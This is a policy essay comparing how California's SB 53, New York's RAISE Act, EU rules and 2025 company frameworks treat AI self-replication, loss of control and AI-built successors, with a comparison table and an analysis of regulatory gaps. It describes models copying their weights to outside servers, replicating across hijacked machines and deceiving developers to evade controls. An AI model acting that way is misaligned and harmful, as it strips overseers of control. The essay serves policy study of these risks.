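California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, ties its reporting rules mostly to harm. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. Developers must report a loss of control or an unauthorised removal of model weights if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

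If a model copied its weights to a stranger's server and hurt nobody, a developer that had signed the EU's Code would have five days to report it. California's law might not require a report unless the model had also deceived the developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

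California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This gives company policies some legal force, although a company can still rewrite its policy.

The 2025 versions of these policies focused on AI that speeds up or automates AI research. A model would reach the highest self-improvement threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework if it could work as a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it made a generation of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework listed replication as a subject for further research and set no threshold for it.

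Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that can replace, at similar cost, any Google team working on improving AI. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, since replaced, had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. When a model crossed a threshold, both policies called for stronger safeguards or further assessment, but neither banned AI systems from helping to build their successors.

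| Text | Variation by people | Successor creation | Automated search | Replication | Responds to | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | No | As part of self-improvement | Only if recursive | Yes | Design and possible rapid growth | No |
| IDAIS, Beijing | No | Yes, if of similar or greater ability | Not named | Yes | Capability without human approval and assistance | No |
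| Recital 110 | No | Yes | Not named | Yes | Risk | Not by itself |
| Code of Practice | Yes, if it alters the risk | Yes | Not named | Yes | Capability, and acts for incident reports | Voluntary |
| Commission guidelines | Yes, above a level of computing | Developer's later versions usually count as the same model | Only through training | No | Amount of computing, as a sign of significant change | No, but they guide enforcement |
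| California's SB 53 | Yes, for substantial changes to covered models | Yes, for covered models | Not named | Only as loss of control or removal of weights | Mostly harm | Yes |
| Company policies of 2025 | No | Yes, through automated research | Not named | No separate threshold | Capability | Partly, through California law |

### What falls between the rules

Laws and company policies cover automated candidate search least. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote only the harness and never trained the model, so by the Commission's count it used no computing for modification. Under the Code, better tools or more computing during use can require a provider to update its risk report. But this duty doesn't apply to a company that runs such a search on somebody else's model, because the company isn't that model's provider.

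The Act also regulates complete AI systems, largely according to what they are for. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a person whose modification makes a system "high-risk" may become its new provider. This could happen to a customer who adapts the coding agent to screen job applicants. A search that makes the agent much better at repairing code probably wouldn't trigger this rule, because the agent's purpose would stay the same. CERRE also notes that the purpose of a general-purpose or agentic system can be hard to determine. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules (Mayer Brown, 2026). The European Commission has described its thinking on how to regulate AI agents as preliminary.

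The rules also have a gap for successors that a company doesn't release. The Code's strictest requirement, a full risk assessment, applies mainly before a model or a deliberate change to one goes on the market. Lighter evaluations continue throughout development, but a company could use version 3 to build version 4 for some time before it had to complete a full assessment. Among the texts in the table, only the Beijing statement requires human approval for every successor of similar or greater ability, and it isn't binding.

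All the texts except the Commission's guidelines and the company policies deal with replication in some form, but the binding duties apply to few developers. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's chairs said they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Training a model with 27 billion weights, the size of the one that crossed Palisade's four machines, on 36 trillion tokens would take about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

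The reporting rule also fits open-weight models badly. The Code defines removing weights as accessing or transferring them from secure storage. If an agent downloads public weights and installs them on a hijacked computer, nothing has left secure storage. The break-in may still be reportable as a cyberattack, but the copying alone wouldn't be.

### Capability thresholds or prohibited acts?

A capability threshold gives people time to prepare. If a model passes a replication test, its developer can improve security before any copy escapes. A ban on unauthorised copies, by contrast, applies only once a copy exists. A threshold also lets people keep using an ability under stronger safeguards.

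But capabilities are hard to measure. The result of a replication test can depend heavily on the harness, and measures of research speed are no more precise. Anthropic's indicators of its own acceleration ranged from about twofold to eightfold, so whether the company had crossed a fivefold threshold would depend on which indicator it chose. A threshold can also come too late, since nobody can recall the open-weight models that already replicate when told to.

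Prohibiting the act itself avoids most of these problems. An unauthorised copy breaks the rule regardless of which model it runs, how little computing was used to train that model, or whether anyone has been harmed. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives unauthorised self-replication as an example of behaviour that red lines should rule out. A prohibition also fits the distinction between controlled and uncontrolled processes, because it would still allow authorised searches and approved successors.

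However, a prohibition has to apply to people, since no court can fine an AI agent, and the copies may be out of reach by the time anyone enforces it. Campaigners for international red lines therefore want developers to provide proof in advance. Fast Company South Africa's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) describes their proposal for technical tests and independent verification, which would keep the law from relying only on liability after harm occurs. Strict proof is probably impossible, because a test can miss a fault that appears only under particular conditions, so developers would have to offer evidence such as a safety case instead.

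The two approaches therefore work best together. A law could prohibit anyone from running a system that starts copies of itself without authorisation, and require stronger evidence of control as a model's measured ability to replicate rises. It could also include Rana and Singh's proposed ban on unsupervised self-deployment.

A general ban on self-improvement would be much harder to justify, even though both groups of scientists dealt with improvement and replication in a single sentence, because it would cover even an agent that edits its own notes under supervision. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, warns that focusing on unimportant routes to catastrophe could hold back innovation, including work that makes AI safer, and distract people from more serious dangers. Even if AI systems would not want to improve themselves, as the title claims, that is little reassurance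 when companies are deliberately automating AI research. Requiring a person to approve each successor produced by that research would address the danger more directly than forbidding improvement.
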